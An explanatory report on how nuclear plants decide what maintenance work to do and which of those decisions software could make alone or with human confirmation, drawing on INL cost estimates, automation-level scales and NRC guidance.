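# Automating and semi-automating work decisions at nuclear power plants

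## How a nuclear plant decides what work to do

A nuclear power plant needs constant repair, inspection, testing and upgrading, and its staff make thousands of decisions a year about what to fix, how urgently, when, and by what instructions. These decisions are part of work management, the industry's term for the process that runs from a reported problem or planned task to finished, documented work. Control of the reactor is separate and stays with the operators in the control room. People make many work management decisions by reading text, such as a description of a leak or a page of a procedure, and making a judgement. Software can now do some of that reading, which raises the question of which decisions it can make alone and which need a person.

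Most plants follow a six-phase process published by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, according to *Smart Planning Support for Nuclear Power Plant Work Planners* (Spielman, Oxstrand and Whitmore, 2020). *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024), from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Department of Energy research laboratory, divides the process into screening, scoping, planning, scheduling, execution and post-execution. It breaks these phases into more than 130 decisions and actions, and lists who takes each one, how often and in how many minutes. The frequencies and times are experts' estimates, and plants order the steps differently, so the breakdown describes a typical plant rather than a specific one. It covers only "online" work, which staff do while the reactor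 runs. Work that must wait for an outage, when the plant shuts down for refuelling and heavy maintenance, follows a similar but separate schedule.

### Where the work comes from

Jobs come from three sources: faults, projects and preventive maintenance. Faults are the most visible, such as a leak an operator sees on rounds, a drift shown by an instrument, or a pump that stops. Projects are planned upgrades and modifications, and engineers have usually spent many hours on one before it enters work management. Preventive maintenance is routine servicing and inspection that catches wear early. For each preventive maintenance task, the plant keeps a template work order, an interval and a due date, and scheduling software produces the next order when it is due.

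Normally, only faults go through screening. A preventive task does too if someone finds that the task is wrong, for example because it calls for servicing a component too often or doing the wrong work on it.

A job leaves a trail of records as it moves along, and Al Rashdan and colleagues assume these yearly volumes for one reactor unit:

| Record | What it is | Number per unit per year |
|---|---|---|
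| Condition report (CR) | A written record of anything found wrong or abnormal | 6,000 |
| Work order | The authorised job | 7,500 |
| Work package | The instructions, permits and documents for carrying out the job | 10,000 |
| Schedule task | A piece of the work with its own time slot and crew | 20,000 |

Preventive maintenance, which is done on a schedule, accounts for 6,000 of the 7,500 work orders, or four in five. Faults account for about 1,100 and projects for 400. The researchers raised the project figure from an estimated 120 because project orders are much larger than the others. Only about one in five condition reports leads to a work order.

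The figure of 6,000 reports is deliberately low. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says in *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a short description of screening software, that a typical US plant may take in 10,000 or more entries a year. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because many plants have more than one reactor unit.

### What counts as adverse to quality

Condition reports go into the plant's corrective action program (CAP), its system for recording, ranking and fixing reported conditions. The reports can be about almost anything. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives a cracked sidewalk as an example of a minor entry, and Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* mentions broken office chairs alongside leaks and broken piping. The plant has to separate serious reports from minor ones, and this sorting has legal consequences because US plants must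 promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality.

A condition adverse to quality (CAQ) is a reported condition that the plant must correct under its quality rules. For a significant condition adverse to quality (SCAQ), the plant must also find the cause and prevent a recurrence. Any other reported condition is "not a CAQ". The quality rules do not require the plant to fix it, though the plant often does.

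Two real reports, anonymized by Al Rashdan and colleagues, illustrate which problems a utility classes as a condition adverse to quality (CAQ). In one, an employee on a walkdown saw dry white boric acid near plant equipment. Many reactors carry boric acid in their cooling water, so a white crust suggests that some of this water has leaked and dried. According to the report, the leak looked inactive, corrosion was minimal or absent, and there was reasonable assurance that emergency cooling flow had not suffered. The utility still classed it as a CAQ. In the other report, half the ceiling lights in a room had failed, leaving one end dark, and the person reporting it asked for new ones. The utility classed that as not a CAQ.

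The label therefore depends on how an issue could affect safety, not on how badly something is broken. The lights had failed and needed a repair, while the equipment near the residue still worked. Staff in the performance improvement group, who normally assign the label, ask whether the issue concerns safety equipment and whether that type of issue can affect the equipment's safety function. A coolant leak can, even though this one had not. If the leak had eaten into a pipe and disabled an emergency cooling line, the plant might well have ranked it as an SCAQ.

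CAQs are fairly common, but SCAQs are very rare. Five utilities gave the INL team 879,485 condition reports, of which the utilities had labelled 18 per cent as CAQs. In a slightly smaller set of about 839,000 reports, the team found 112 SCAQs. At that rate, a unit with 6,000 reports a year would have fewer than one SCAQ a year, though the rate at any one plant could differ considerably because each utility applies its own criteria.

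### One job from start to finish

Suppose that the boric acid came from a valve, and that the valve needs new packing, the seal around its stem.

Any employee who sees the residue can report it. They first look for a tag on the equipment and search earlier reports, because about one observation in three is already in the system. If the observation is new, the employee writes a CR, and screening begins. Operations staff check the master equipment list, the plant's register of its components, to see whether the valve is critical. They also make the operability determination, which is a judgement about whether equipment named in the operating licence can still perform its safety function. To make it, they consult the technical specifications, the part of the licence that lists which equipment must work and what the plant must do when it does not. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that this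 check is trivial for about nine reports in ten and takes around 40 minutes for the rest.

Several departments then review the same report. Maintenance, operations and engineering each have a CAP coordinator, who checks that the report is accurate and complete and ranks its significance using criteria in the CAP procedure. The coordinator also decides whether the plant needs a compensatory action, a temporary measure that limits risk until the repair, such as putting a bucket under a leak. Maintenance staff search two years of records for the same fault. Radiation protection and chemistry staff look for contamination or a chemical release, and engineers judge whether the equipment needs a modification. Performance improvement staff set the CAQ flag and rate severity, meaning the consequences for the plant.

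The departments then meet. The INL team assumes that five people spend half an hour on a day's 25 reports, and some plants also hold a prescreening meeting that takes another half hour. Out of 100 reports, 45 lead to a work request, and 18 of those requests become work orders.

Scoping settles what the job involves and roughly when it should happen. The main person involved is a senior reactor operator (SRO), who holds the regulator's licence to direct the operation of a reactor. In this phase the SRO works for the maintenance department and so knows both operations and maintenance. The SRO checks whether an existing order for the same valve can absorb the new one, then uses the work management procedure to set the job's priority, which is how urgent it is. The equipment's criticality, which is how important it is, comes mostly from the master equipment list. The SRO also decides whether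 the job can be done with the reactor running. Nearly half of all orders are assigned to an outage instead, and cycle planners in the work management department tentatively schedule the rest for a particular week.

Maintenance staff next split the work order into activities, since the crew may need scaffolding to reach the valve and may have to strip insulation off it. Staff then make many checks, including whether the job would force the reactor to reduce power or disturb the nuclear reaction, whether the backup for this equipment is due for work in the same week, and whether the job clashes with a required test or a cold spell. Operations staff do most of these checks using system drawings, procedures and the technical specifications, while chemistry and security staff do the checks in their own areas. The last step is risk screening, which checks how planned work, alone or combined with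 other work, changes the plant's risk. Engineers enter the state of the equipment into a software model of plant risk, and cycle planners consider everything due that week, including hazards the model doesn't cover. At the end of scoping, the work order has a priority, a set of activities and a provisional week.

The work planner first decides whether the job needs a work package. Routine, low-risk jobs, such as tightening a nut on a flange, do not. The planner sends them to a "fix-it-now" team with brief instructions, and they go straight onto the schedule. The INL estimates imply that about one in four jobs that reach the planner takes this route. The failed lights might too, if nobody needs scaffolding to reach them.

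The valve needs a package, so the planner looks for an earlier one for similar work and either updates it or starts afresh. To write the instructions, the planner draws on manuals, drawings, lessons from other plants and comments from the last crew. The package also covers fire and radiation controls, the workers' qualifications, the parts list and the request to isolate the valve from the rest of the plant. A reviewer approves the finished package.

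Much of this depends on experience and guesswork. Spielman and colleagues found that planners often come from the maintenance trades and rely on veteran supervisors for information missing from the records. Planners confirm the plan with a walkdown of the site, but a walkdown shows only the outside of a valve. When the crew opens it, they may find damage that requires unplanned work, which the trade calls discovery work, and the job can go back to the planner. Planners protect the schedule with generous time estimates. Sometimes they also write a dummy work package, schedule it directly after the real one, and discard it if the crew finds no such damage.

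In scheduling, the team turns packages into schedule tasks and matches the tasks with people. If a week has too much work, schedulers can use overtime, hire contractors, load crews beyond their nominal capacity or drop tasks. If it has too little, they add low-priority jobs. They then put the tasks in a sensible order and freeze the week's schedule. After the plan is reviewed at a certification meeting, the cycle planner hands it to a workweek manager, and crews receive a schedule each day.

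Before the maintenance crew can begin, radiation protection staff may need to survey the area, and operations staff isolate and tag the valve. The crew also collects parts, tools and lubricants and checks in with operations. It then repacks the valve and records what it did in the work package. The maintenance supervisor approves the work, and staff close out the package once they have checked that it is complete.

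In post-execution, work management staff gather figures on how the week went, the departments analyse them, and the findings are discussed at a critique meeting. Staff then document the shortfalls. The next planner has this record and the crew's notes in the closed package to work from.

### Why so many procedures, and why automate

Nearly every task at a nuclear plant has a standard procedure, and the industry relies on workers following it exactly. Spielman and colleagues credit this habit with helping to keep plants safe for decades. The habit also divides a single job among many people, because a repair to one valve can affect the reactor's cooling, workers' radiation dose, the plant's chemistry and its security, and a different department oversees each. Al Rashdan and colleagues add that the industry's unusual regulation has slowed its move towards automation.

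Deciding what work to do takes a lot of labour. A simple task can cost tens of thousands of dollars once a plant counts the time of everyone who handled it, and the preparation often costs more than the repair. Ahmad Al Rashdan told Reuters Events that other industries cut such costs by automating, while nuclear plants kept relying on people and became expensive by comparison. Utilities also have reasons to automate besides cost, since the veterans whom planners consult are retiring. Screening also varies with the reviewer's experience and familiarity with the issue, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, so two teams may rank the same report differently.

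### Full and partial automation

In full automation, the machine's decision takes effect without a person confirming it. In partial automation, or semi-automation, the machine proposes, drafts or sorts, and a person makes or confirms the decision.

If software labels the report about the lights "not a CAQ" and nobody reviews the label, the plant has fully automated that decision. If a performance improvement specialist sees the label and accepts or changes it, the automation is partial, even if the specialist accepts the label almost every time. The terms "fully automated" and "partially automated" apply to single decisions, not to whole phases. A plant could let software alone decide whether a report concerns equipment and still have operations staff make every operability determination.

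In the scheme proposed by Al Rashdan and colleagues, software can decide by itself whether a report concerns equipment. When a CAP coordinator checks a report for accuracy, the software only finds or summarises similar past reports, and the coordinator still has to review the result. Craig Primer, who directs plant modernisation research at INL, drew a similar distinction for Reuters Events by comparing AI with car safety systems. He said the industry for now uses AI like a collision warning, which leaves the driver to act, though it could eventually act like automatic braking. He would keep people in charge of any decision with serious consequences.

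## Degrees of automation for a single decision

Partial automation covers very different ways of working. Software might find old reports about similar leaks and leave the specialist to choose a label, or it might fill in the label so that the specialist only has to click. Full automation also varies. A plant can give staff time to stop a machine's decision, tell them about it afterwards, or leave them out. Researchers have studied these differences since the 1970s, mostly for vehicles and control rooms, and their scales of automation also help with decisions such as whether a condition report describes a CAQ.

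### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale roughly as follows:

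| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
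| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The biggest change comes between level 5, where a decision takes effect only if a person approves it, and level 6, where it takes effect unless a person objects. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards.

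The lower levels fit some decisions better than others. A planner looking for an earlier work package to reuse could get a full list (level 2), a shortlist (level 3) or a single suggestion (level 4), and each would save a different amount of searching. The CAQ decision has so few possible answers that listing them would not help.

In the published scale, a level 6 machine waits before it acts, but Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us...*, describe it as one that acts, informs the operator and then allows a set time to intervene. The difference matters a great deal for an action that can't be undone, but less for a label in a database if nobody relies on the label before the time runs out.

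Critics complained that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose, and Sheridan replied that he and Verplank never intended it to. The scale is also limited because it gives one number to a decision that has several parts.

### Four stages within a decision

Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

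For the boric acid report, gathering means collecting the report's text, the equipment's entry in the master equipment list and any earlier reports. Analysis means determining whether the white residue indicates a leak that could affect safety equipment. The choice is between "CAQ" and "not a CAQ", and acting means entering the label in the corrective action program. A plant could automate nearly all of the gathering and leave the choice entirely to a specialist.

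Software can influence a decision even when a person makes the final choice. If it summarises the report and leaves out where the residue was, a specialist with full authority over the label may still choose the wrong one because of that earlier error. In most work management decisions, acting on the choice is a small step. An underwater vehicle has to move an arm, whereas screening software only has to fill in a field, so software that can choose a label needs little extra technical work to apply it.

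To decide how far to automate each stage, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider the effects on people: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the automation's reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision and how easily the system fits with others. Dickerson and colleagues interpret the model as favouring machines for lower-level tasks, such as perceiving and identifying things, and people for decisions.

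### The regulator's levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants, published a shorter scale in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261, May 2023). The labels below use the NRC's wording, and the last column is a paraphrase.

| Level | NRC label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "AI Not Used" | No AI or autonomy in systems or processes |
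| 1 | "Insight (Human decision-making assisted by a machine)" | AI for optimisation, guidance or business processes, with no effect on plant safety, security or control |
| 2 | "Collaboration (Human decision-making augmented by a machine)" | AI recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3 | "Operation (Machine decision-making supervised by a human)" | AI decisions and operations that could affect safety, security or control, under human oversight |
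| 4 | "Fully Autonomous (Machine decision-making with no human intervention)" | AI that operates, controls and adapts without relying on human oversight, and could affect safety, security or control |

The NRC calls these levels "notional". They are not legal requirements, which appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The NRC says in its plan that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny, and leaves the requirements for each level to later work.

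The table's levels depend on both who decides and whether the decision could affect safety, which makes some work management software hard to place. For example, suppose software labels the report about the failed lights "not a CAQ" and nobody reviews the label. The software has made the decision alone, which matches the name of Level 4, but the decision has no effect on safety, which matches the description of Level 1. The table has no level for fully automating a harmless decision, even though a cautious plant would probably automate harmless decisions first.

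Plant staff also can't tell which reports are harmless until a person or software has screened them. The same software would read the report about the lights and the one about boric acid, and a wrong label on the second could affect safety. On a natural reading, screening software belongs at Level 2 or above, even if most reports it handles are trivial.

The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows rules that people wrote in advance, as when a protection system shuts the reactor down because a measurement has passed a limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. By these definitions, a rule that sends every report containing "boric acid" to engineering would be automation, while a model that learned to assign CAQ labels from old reports would be closer to autonomy. Al Rashdan and colleagues, like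 most people in the field, call both automation.

*FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2025), by the NRC's chief AI officer, Scott Flanders, sets out how the agency's own staff should use AI, for instance to summarise meetings or prepare inspections. It does not address what plants may automate. It contains no autonomy levels and does not mention NUREG-2261, so it does not change the levels in that 2023 plan, which runs through fiscal year 2027.

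### Five ways to share one decision

To build screening software, a plant needs more detail than either scale provides. It has to decide what the specialist sees on the screen, what happens if the specialist is busy, and whose name goes on the record. The five arrangements below are ordered from least to most automated.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | If the person does nothing | Who goes on record as the decider |
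|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The new report, with similar past reports and their labels | The report waits without a label | The person |
| Pre-filled answer | The report with a proposed label, to confirm or change | The report waits without a label | The person |
| Veto | The report, a proposed label and a deadline | The label takes effect at the deadline | The software, or the person who overrode it |
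| Referral | Only the reports on which the software has a low confidence score | Confident labels take effect; referred reports wait | The software for confident labels, the person for referred reports |
| Audit | A sample of reports that the software has already labelled | Every label stands | The software, or the auditor who corrected it |

Plants could keep the record differently. The last column gives the entry that would match what actually happened.

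The arrangements differ most when the software is wrong, and software could plausibly misclassify the boric acid report. A model that gave too much weight to the report's reassuring wording about an inactive leak might label the report "not a CAQ", although the utility classed it as a CAQ.

With retrieval, the software never proposes a label, so it cannot mislead the specialist with a wrong one. It might find five earlier reports of dried boric acid, four of them labeled CAQs, and the specialist would probably follow the precedent. If it returned irrelevant reports about dust and old paint, the specialist would lose a few minutes but would still have to read the new report and decide. If the software failed completely, specialists would screen reports as they do today, which would be slower than screening with its help.

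Suppose the software wrongly pre-fills "not a CAQ" on a report of a coolant leak that has stopped. A specialist who knows that such leaks still matter will change the answer, but one with 25 reports to finish before a meeting may click "confirm". The record names the specialist as the decider either way, without showing how much thought went into the click. A plant could ask for a short reason with each confirmation, or hide the proposed label until the specialist has entered their own, but both would use up some of the time the software was meant to save. Experiments can measure how often people catch wrong proposals.

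Under the veto arrangement, the same proposal might take effect at four o'clock unless someone objects. If the specialist is ill that day, the wrong label goes through. When nobody objects, the plant can't tell whether the specialist agreed with the label or never opened the report. This is full automation because nobody has to confirm the label, even though someone could have stopped it. The plant could require a click for every "not a CAQ" label and let only CAQ labels take effect by default. A person would then have to confirm the label on the boric acid report, but the plant would save little work because about four in five reports are not CAQs.

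Referral depends on the confidence score. Suppose the plant lets the software decide whenever its score is 0.95 or higher, a threshold the plant would have to set from test results. If the boric acid report scores 0.80, it goes to a specialist, who decides as before. If it scores 0.97, the wrong label takes effect and nobody sees the report. Referral therefore protects the plant only if the software tends to score low when it is wrong. Because the confident cases are fully automated and the rest only partially, the claim that a plant has "automated screening" would omit the most important figure, how many reports fall on each side of the threshold.

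With an audit, the software labels everything and staff check some of the labels later. If they check 5 per cent at random, the boric acid report has a one in twenty chance of being checked. A unit with 6,000 reports a year would need 300 checks, or a little over one per working day. This is enough to measure common errors, but far too few to measure errors in the rarest and most serious reports. If the software mislabels one report in fifty, the auditors should find about six mistakes a year. But at the rate of significant conditions (SCAQs) in the utilities' data that Al Rashdan and colleagues collected, a random 5 per cent sample would include one about every 25 years. Auditors would do better to check every report that mentions, say, reactor coolant, and a small sample of the others.

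A plant can combine these arrangements, for example by auditing the confident labels in a referral system. It can also use different arrangements for different decisions about the same report, such as referral for the CAQ label and retrieval for the operability determination.

In the NRC's terms, the pre-filled answer fits Level 2 and the veto fits Level 3. The NRC's table does not make clear whether auditing a sample after the fact counts as human oversight. If it does, the audited software is at Level 3; otherwise, it is at Level 4.

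### Function allocation

Function allocation means assigning each function to a person, a machine or both. Dickerson and colleagues at the NRC reduce it to two questions: whether a system must be fully automatic, for example for safety, and whether it can be. Few systems meet both conditions, so people and machines share most tasks.

In the oldest method, the designer assigns each function to people or machines, whichever perform it better, using a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951 in a report on air traffic control. Fitts thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. He thought machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, deducing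 and calculating, and doing many things at once.

The Fitts list, which assigns tasks to people or machines according to which does them better, is difficult to apply to CAQ screening. Labelling thousands of reports a year is repetitive work that suits a machine, but each label also takes judgement, which the list assigns to people. The list is also dated on recall, because it assigns remembering old facts to people, while in the retrieval arrangement software does this.

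*Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* (Kovesdi, 2022) collects these and other objections. Critics say that people and machines cooperate on a function more often than either handles it alone, and that the best division depends on circumstances that a general list cannot cover. They also describe a "leftover problem", in which designers automate whatever they can and give people the remaining tasks, whether or not those make a sensible job. Referral could have this effect, since it removes the easy reports and leaves specialists with the ambiguous ones. Kovesdi notes that many researchers still consider the list a useful starting point.

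Automation also creates work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites earlier researchers who observed that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. Screening software would need the same work. If a plant changed its CAQ criteria, someone would have to notice that a model trained on old labels was still applying the old criteria, and that person would need to know how to screen reports unaided.

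Nuclear engineers have had more formal methods since 1983, when the NRC published a procedure meant to make the allocation of functions to people or automation orderly and rational. Under the NRC's current review guide, NUREG-0711 (2012), an applicant should break the plant's goals down into functions, link the functions to equipment, and give technical reasons for each allocation. In 2015 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, turned this into a 17-step process with a graded approach, so that some changes need less analysis than others.

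Kovesdi argues that these methods suit new plants better than existing ones. They assume a system designed from scratch, whereas an existing plant usually buys a commercial product that it can configure in only a few ways. They concentrate on safety systems and provide little guidance on the cost of producing power, and there are few public examples to copy. They also analyse the individual operator more than the team. This matters for condition reports because if software sets the CAQ label before the screening meeting, it may change what the other departments check.

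*A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes several newer methods that start from the work as a whole. One of them, cognitive work analysis, begins with the goals and limits of the work before anyone assigns tasks. One of its tools is a grid of functions against situations. For CAQ screening, the grid might show that a four o'clock veto deadline works on a weekday, when a specialist is at a desk, but not on a Sunday or during an outage, when there may be far more reports.

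System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead identifies ways an instruction or decision could cause harm. An analyst applying it to the CAQ label would ask what happens if a real leak doesn't get the label or gets it too late, and which check would catch the error. According to Kovesdi, researchers have combined STPA with cognitive work analysis to write requirements for software that supports a plant's preventive maintenance program. He also suggests using cognitive work analysis to judge whether a plant's staff are ready for a new tool such as electronic work packages. These uses are promising because they concern work management itself, but he gives no measurements of whether plants that use such methods divide the work any better.

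Researchers agree more about how much to automate. Dickerson and colleagues found overwhelming support for moderate automation, at about levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, in their review of 123 sources published after 1983. Nearly all the papers that discussed how to keep people involved supported leaving them with authority over decisions, and many warned against automating every task just because it is possible. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) already presented intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, in contrast to the traditional practice of giving a task entirely to the person or to the machine.

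This consensus is weaker evidence for work management than for control rooms. The review, which is not yet peer-reviewed, was written to inform the design of control rooms, where an operator may have to take over from a failing machine within moments and so must know what the plant is doing. A specialist screening condition reports usually has hours and can reread the report. Much of the literature also predates software that can interpret free text. The concern about losing skills applies much more directly to work management, since people who stop screening reports will get worse at it. One remedy in the review is for people to occasionally do an automated task themselves, which at a plant could mean screening one day's reports a month without the software.

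The papers on keeping people involved also preferred adjusting the division of work as conditions change to keeping it fixed. In one experiment that Dickerson and colleagues describe, a person and a robot assembled a device together, and the robot took on more tasks whenever the person slowed down or made too many errors. A screening system could similarly take more reports on a busy day, but it would then make more decisions alone when staff had the least time to check them. A few papers proposed leaving the most uncertain and complex tasks to people, on the grounds that people make better use of context.

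## Which work decisions could be automated, and what that would save

General methods for dividing work between people and machines give a plant little idea of how much money each decision involves. For work management, the most detailed estimate comes from Al Rashdan and colleagues, who worked out what each of the 131 steps in the process costs a reactor unit today and judged that software could remove about three-quarters of the total. That figure is a ceiling, because they calculated the savings for most steps as if software replaced the person completely, even where a person would still check the result.

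### How the researchers costed a step

ScottMadden, a management consultancy, helped check the industry experts' estimates of how long each step takes. The researchers multiplied each step's time and frequency by the number of reports, orders, packages or schedule tasks that a unit handles in a year, and then by $200 an hour, their estimate of the average cost of plant staff.

They then matched the steps to ten types of software function. They chose functions instead of specific models so that a plant could switch to a better model and keep the same map.

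| Function | What the software does | Maximum saving per unit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Applies a procedure, manual or licence document to a case | $3.99M |
| Generation | Drafts new text, such as work instructions | $3.58M |
| Structuring | Extracts data from documents, such as a list of parts | $3.50M |
| Comparison | Finds similar records | $3.21M |
| Supervised classification | Assigns labels learned from past labelled records | $2.92M |
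| Summarisation | Condenses long documents | $2.72M |
| Estimation | Predicts a quantity, such as the hours a job needs | $1.21M |
| Unsupervised classification | Sorts records without labelled examples | $1.11M |
| Guidance | Advises a person who is writing | $0.86M |
| Insertion | Suggests the next words to a person who is writing | $0.86M |

The savings in the table add up to $23.9 million, which is more than the whole process costs, because they overlap. Several functions can often do the same step, and the researchers counted the full saving for each. A plant that used two of them on one step would save that time only once.

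An employee who notices dried boric acid on a valve has to find out whether somebody has already reported it, which is one of the first steps in screening.

| Part of the step | Minutes | Times per 100 new reports | Average minutes per new report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a tag or an earlier report | 3 | 150 | 4.5 |
| If there is one, add comments to it | 2 | 50 | 1.0 |
| If there is none, write a new report | 5 | 100 | 5.0 |
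| Total | | | 10.5 |

A third of the conditions staff notice are already in the system, so staff search for an existing report 150 times for every 100 new reports they file. This checking takes 10.5 minutes per new report. At 6,000 new reports a year, that adds up to 1,050 hours, or $210,000.

In the automated version, comparison software searches the old reports for a match. If it finds one, generation software adds the new details to the existing report. Al Rashdan and colleagues count all the time for both tasks as saved. If there is no match, guidance and insertion software helps the employee write the report, and the researchers assume this halves the five minutes that writing takes. The total saving is 8 minutes out of 10.5, or 76 per cent, worth $160,000 a year.

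That is the saving if the software's yes-or-no decision is final. A plant might prefer to have the employee check that the old report describes the same leak, since a false match would leave a new leak without its own report. If that check took one minute per match, the saving would fall to about $150,000. The researchers' method has no way to include the time spent checking.

### Savings by phase

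| Phase | Present cost per unit per year | Maximum saving | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | $7.79M | $7.72M | 99.1% |
| Scoping | $2.50M | $2.13M | 85.2% |
| Execution | $4.45M | $1.78M | 40.1% |
| Scheduling | $1.96M | $1.32M | 67.2% |
| Screening | $1.53M | $0.88M | 57.6% |
| Post-execution | $0.16M | $0.14M | 84.4% |
| Sum of the phases | $18.39M | $13.97M | 76.0% |

The last row is not from the study. The study's executive summary gives a total saving of $14.5 million, but the six phase savings it lists add up to only $13.97 million, and the gap is too large to be a rounding error. A later table repeats the six figures without a total. The detailed costs of the steps support the lower figure, so about $14.0 million is safer to use.

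At $200 an hour, the present cost equals about 92,000 hours of work a year, or 46 people working 2,000 hours each. The maximum saving equals the work of about 35 of those people.

The process costs about $1,800 for each of the 10,000 work packages, not counting the repair itself, which the researchers left out. This is far below the "tens of thousands" of dollars that they quote from a utility's study of a simple task. In *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Decisions using Artificial Intelligence*, Murray (2024), one of the researchers, later put the cost of a routine task at thousands of dollars per package, which fits the step costs better.

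Planning accounts for 42 per cent of the cost and 55 per cent of the saving, and takes nearly four hours of staff time per package. The most expensive steps are reviewing and approving the finished package ($867,000 a year), identifying parts and materials ($667,000), ordering parts that take a long time to arrive ($567,000) and checking engineering and operations documents ($550,000). Reserving parts is the only planning task the researchers found that AI would not take over, because it consists of typing data into a system, which ordinary data software could handle.

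Software may not yet be able to plan a job, despite the possible saving of 99.1 per cent. Al Rashdan and colleagues consider classification and comparison ready for plants to use, but not generation, review or structuring, on which planning depends most. They rate summarisation as ready in one passage but not in another. Classification and comparison could save at most $3.3 million of the $7.7 million in planning. Across all phases they could save at most $7.2 million, and probably much less once the overlaps are removed.

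The evidence for structuring, the function with the largest saving in planning, is thin. The researchers used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to check whether more than 1,600 work procedures concerned fire protection or a fire hazard, based on their opening pages. They compared its answers with those of a simpler model based on a list of fire-related words. The two models agreed on nearly all the procedures, mostly because few had anything to do with fire. At least one model flagged 82 procedures, but both flagged only 27. In one disagreement, the language model flagged, with good reason, a procedure for digging trenches near gas lines that contained none of the listed words. But the researchers had no set of correct answers, so they could not measure either model's accuracy.

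The test is also dated, since Mistral-7B could read only about two pages at a time and newer models can read far more. Reading more at once would remove one obstacle to automated planning, but a plant would still have to test whether the resulting packages were correct.

The industry has so far given much of its attention to screening, which accounts for only 6 per cent of the possible saving. Scoping accounts for more than twice as much and relies mostly on the same functions. Automating just its most expensive step, splitting a work order into activities, could save about $400,000 a year.

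### Steps with no AI saving

The researchers assign no saving to 20 of the 131 steps, which together cost $2.6 million a year. They explain most of these exclusions by phase rather than by step, so where a few steps are placed below, such as the weekly handover, is a judgement.

| Reason for no saving | Steps | Present cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| People need to meet, discuss and coordinate | Prescreening meeting; preparing for the screening meeting; screening meeting; certification meeting; changes made after it; handover to the workweek manager; critique meeting | $647,000 |
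| The decision depends on broad staff experience | Compensatory actions chosen by maintenance, by operations and by engineering | $45,000 |
| The decision is too risky and complex | Risk screening of a job; combined risk screening of the week's work | $248,000 |
| The work is physical, or involves dealing directly with the schedule and other staff | Reviewing the daily schedule; collecting parts; storing parts; checking in with operations | $1,310,000 |
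| A database query or existing label is enough | Looking up how late a preventive task may run; checking that every task has people assigned; finding staff shortages or surpluses; removing low-priority work from the week | $355,000 |

Risk screening gets no AI saving because the researchers think it needs human expertise and extensive knowledge of the plant. Checking that every task has people assigned also gets none, but because it is too simple to need AI. A plant could fully automate the steps in the last row with ordinary software. They are probably among the safest to automate, since a query follows fixed rules and staff can test it completely. Including them would raise the savings ceiling from $14.0 million to about $14.3 million.

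The other exclusions vary in strength. Excluding physical work, such as carrying a valve stem from the warehouse, makes sense because a language model can't do it. The case for excluding review of the daily schedule is weaker, because that task is mostly reading, and software could plausibly pick out the lines that matter to each crew. Preparing for the screening meeting also looks more open to automation than the zero assigned to it suggests. The meetings could be shorter if software settled the trivial reports beforehand, although attendees might then miss a connection between two reports.

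Compensatory actions cost only $45,000 a year, so a plant loses little by leaving these decisions to staff. For example, deciding to put a bucket under a leak takes seconds, and the person deciding may know that the last bucket overflowed.

### What human checking would do to the savings

Al Rashdan and colleagues call their main simplification "maximum automation credit". Where software would only speed up a person's work, they counted all the time that work now takes as saved, rather than estimating the actual saving. The exceptions are guidance and insertion, where they assumed the person would still spend half the present time.

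For example, the researchers count 98 per cent of the time that a maintenance coordinator spends checking condition reports as saved, although the coordinator would still have to review what the software finds. Throughout the map, they credit partial automation with the same savings as full automation, so a plant cannot use the estimate to compare the two.

A rough correction is to assume that people still spend some time checking. The table shows the savings that remain if checking takes a quarter or a half of the time the researchers counted as saved.

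| Phase | Maximum saving | Quarter of the time kept | Half of the time kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | $0.88M | $0.66M | $0.44M |
| Scoping | $2.13M | $1.60M | $1.07M |
| Planning | $7.72M | $5.79M | $3.86M |
| Scheduling | $1.32M | $0.99M | $0.66M |
| Execution | $1.78M | $1.34M | $0.89M |
| Post-execution | $0.14M | $0.11M | $0.07M |
| Total | $13.97M | $10.48M | $6.99M |

The correction cuts slightly too much, because it also reduces the savings from guidance and insertion, which the researchers had already halved. Keeping those savings at their halved values would raise the two totals to about $10.6 million and $7.3 million.

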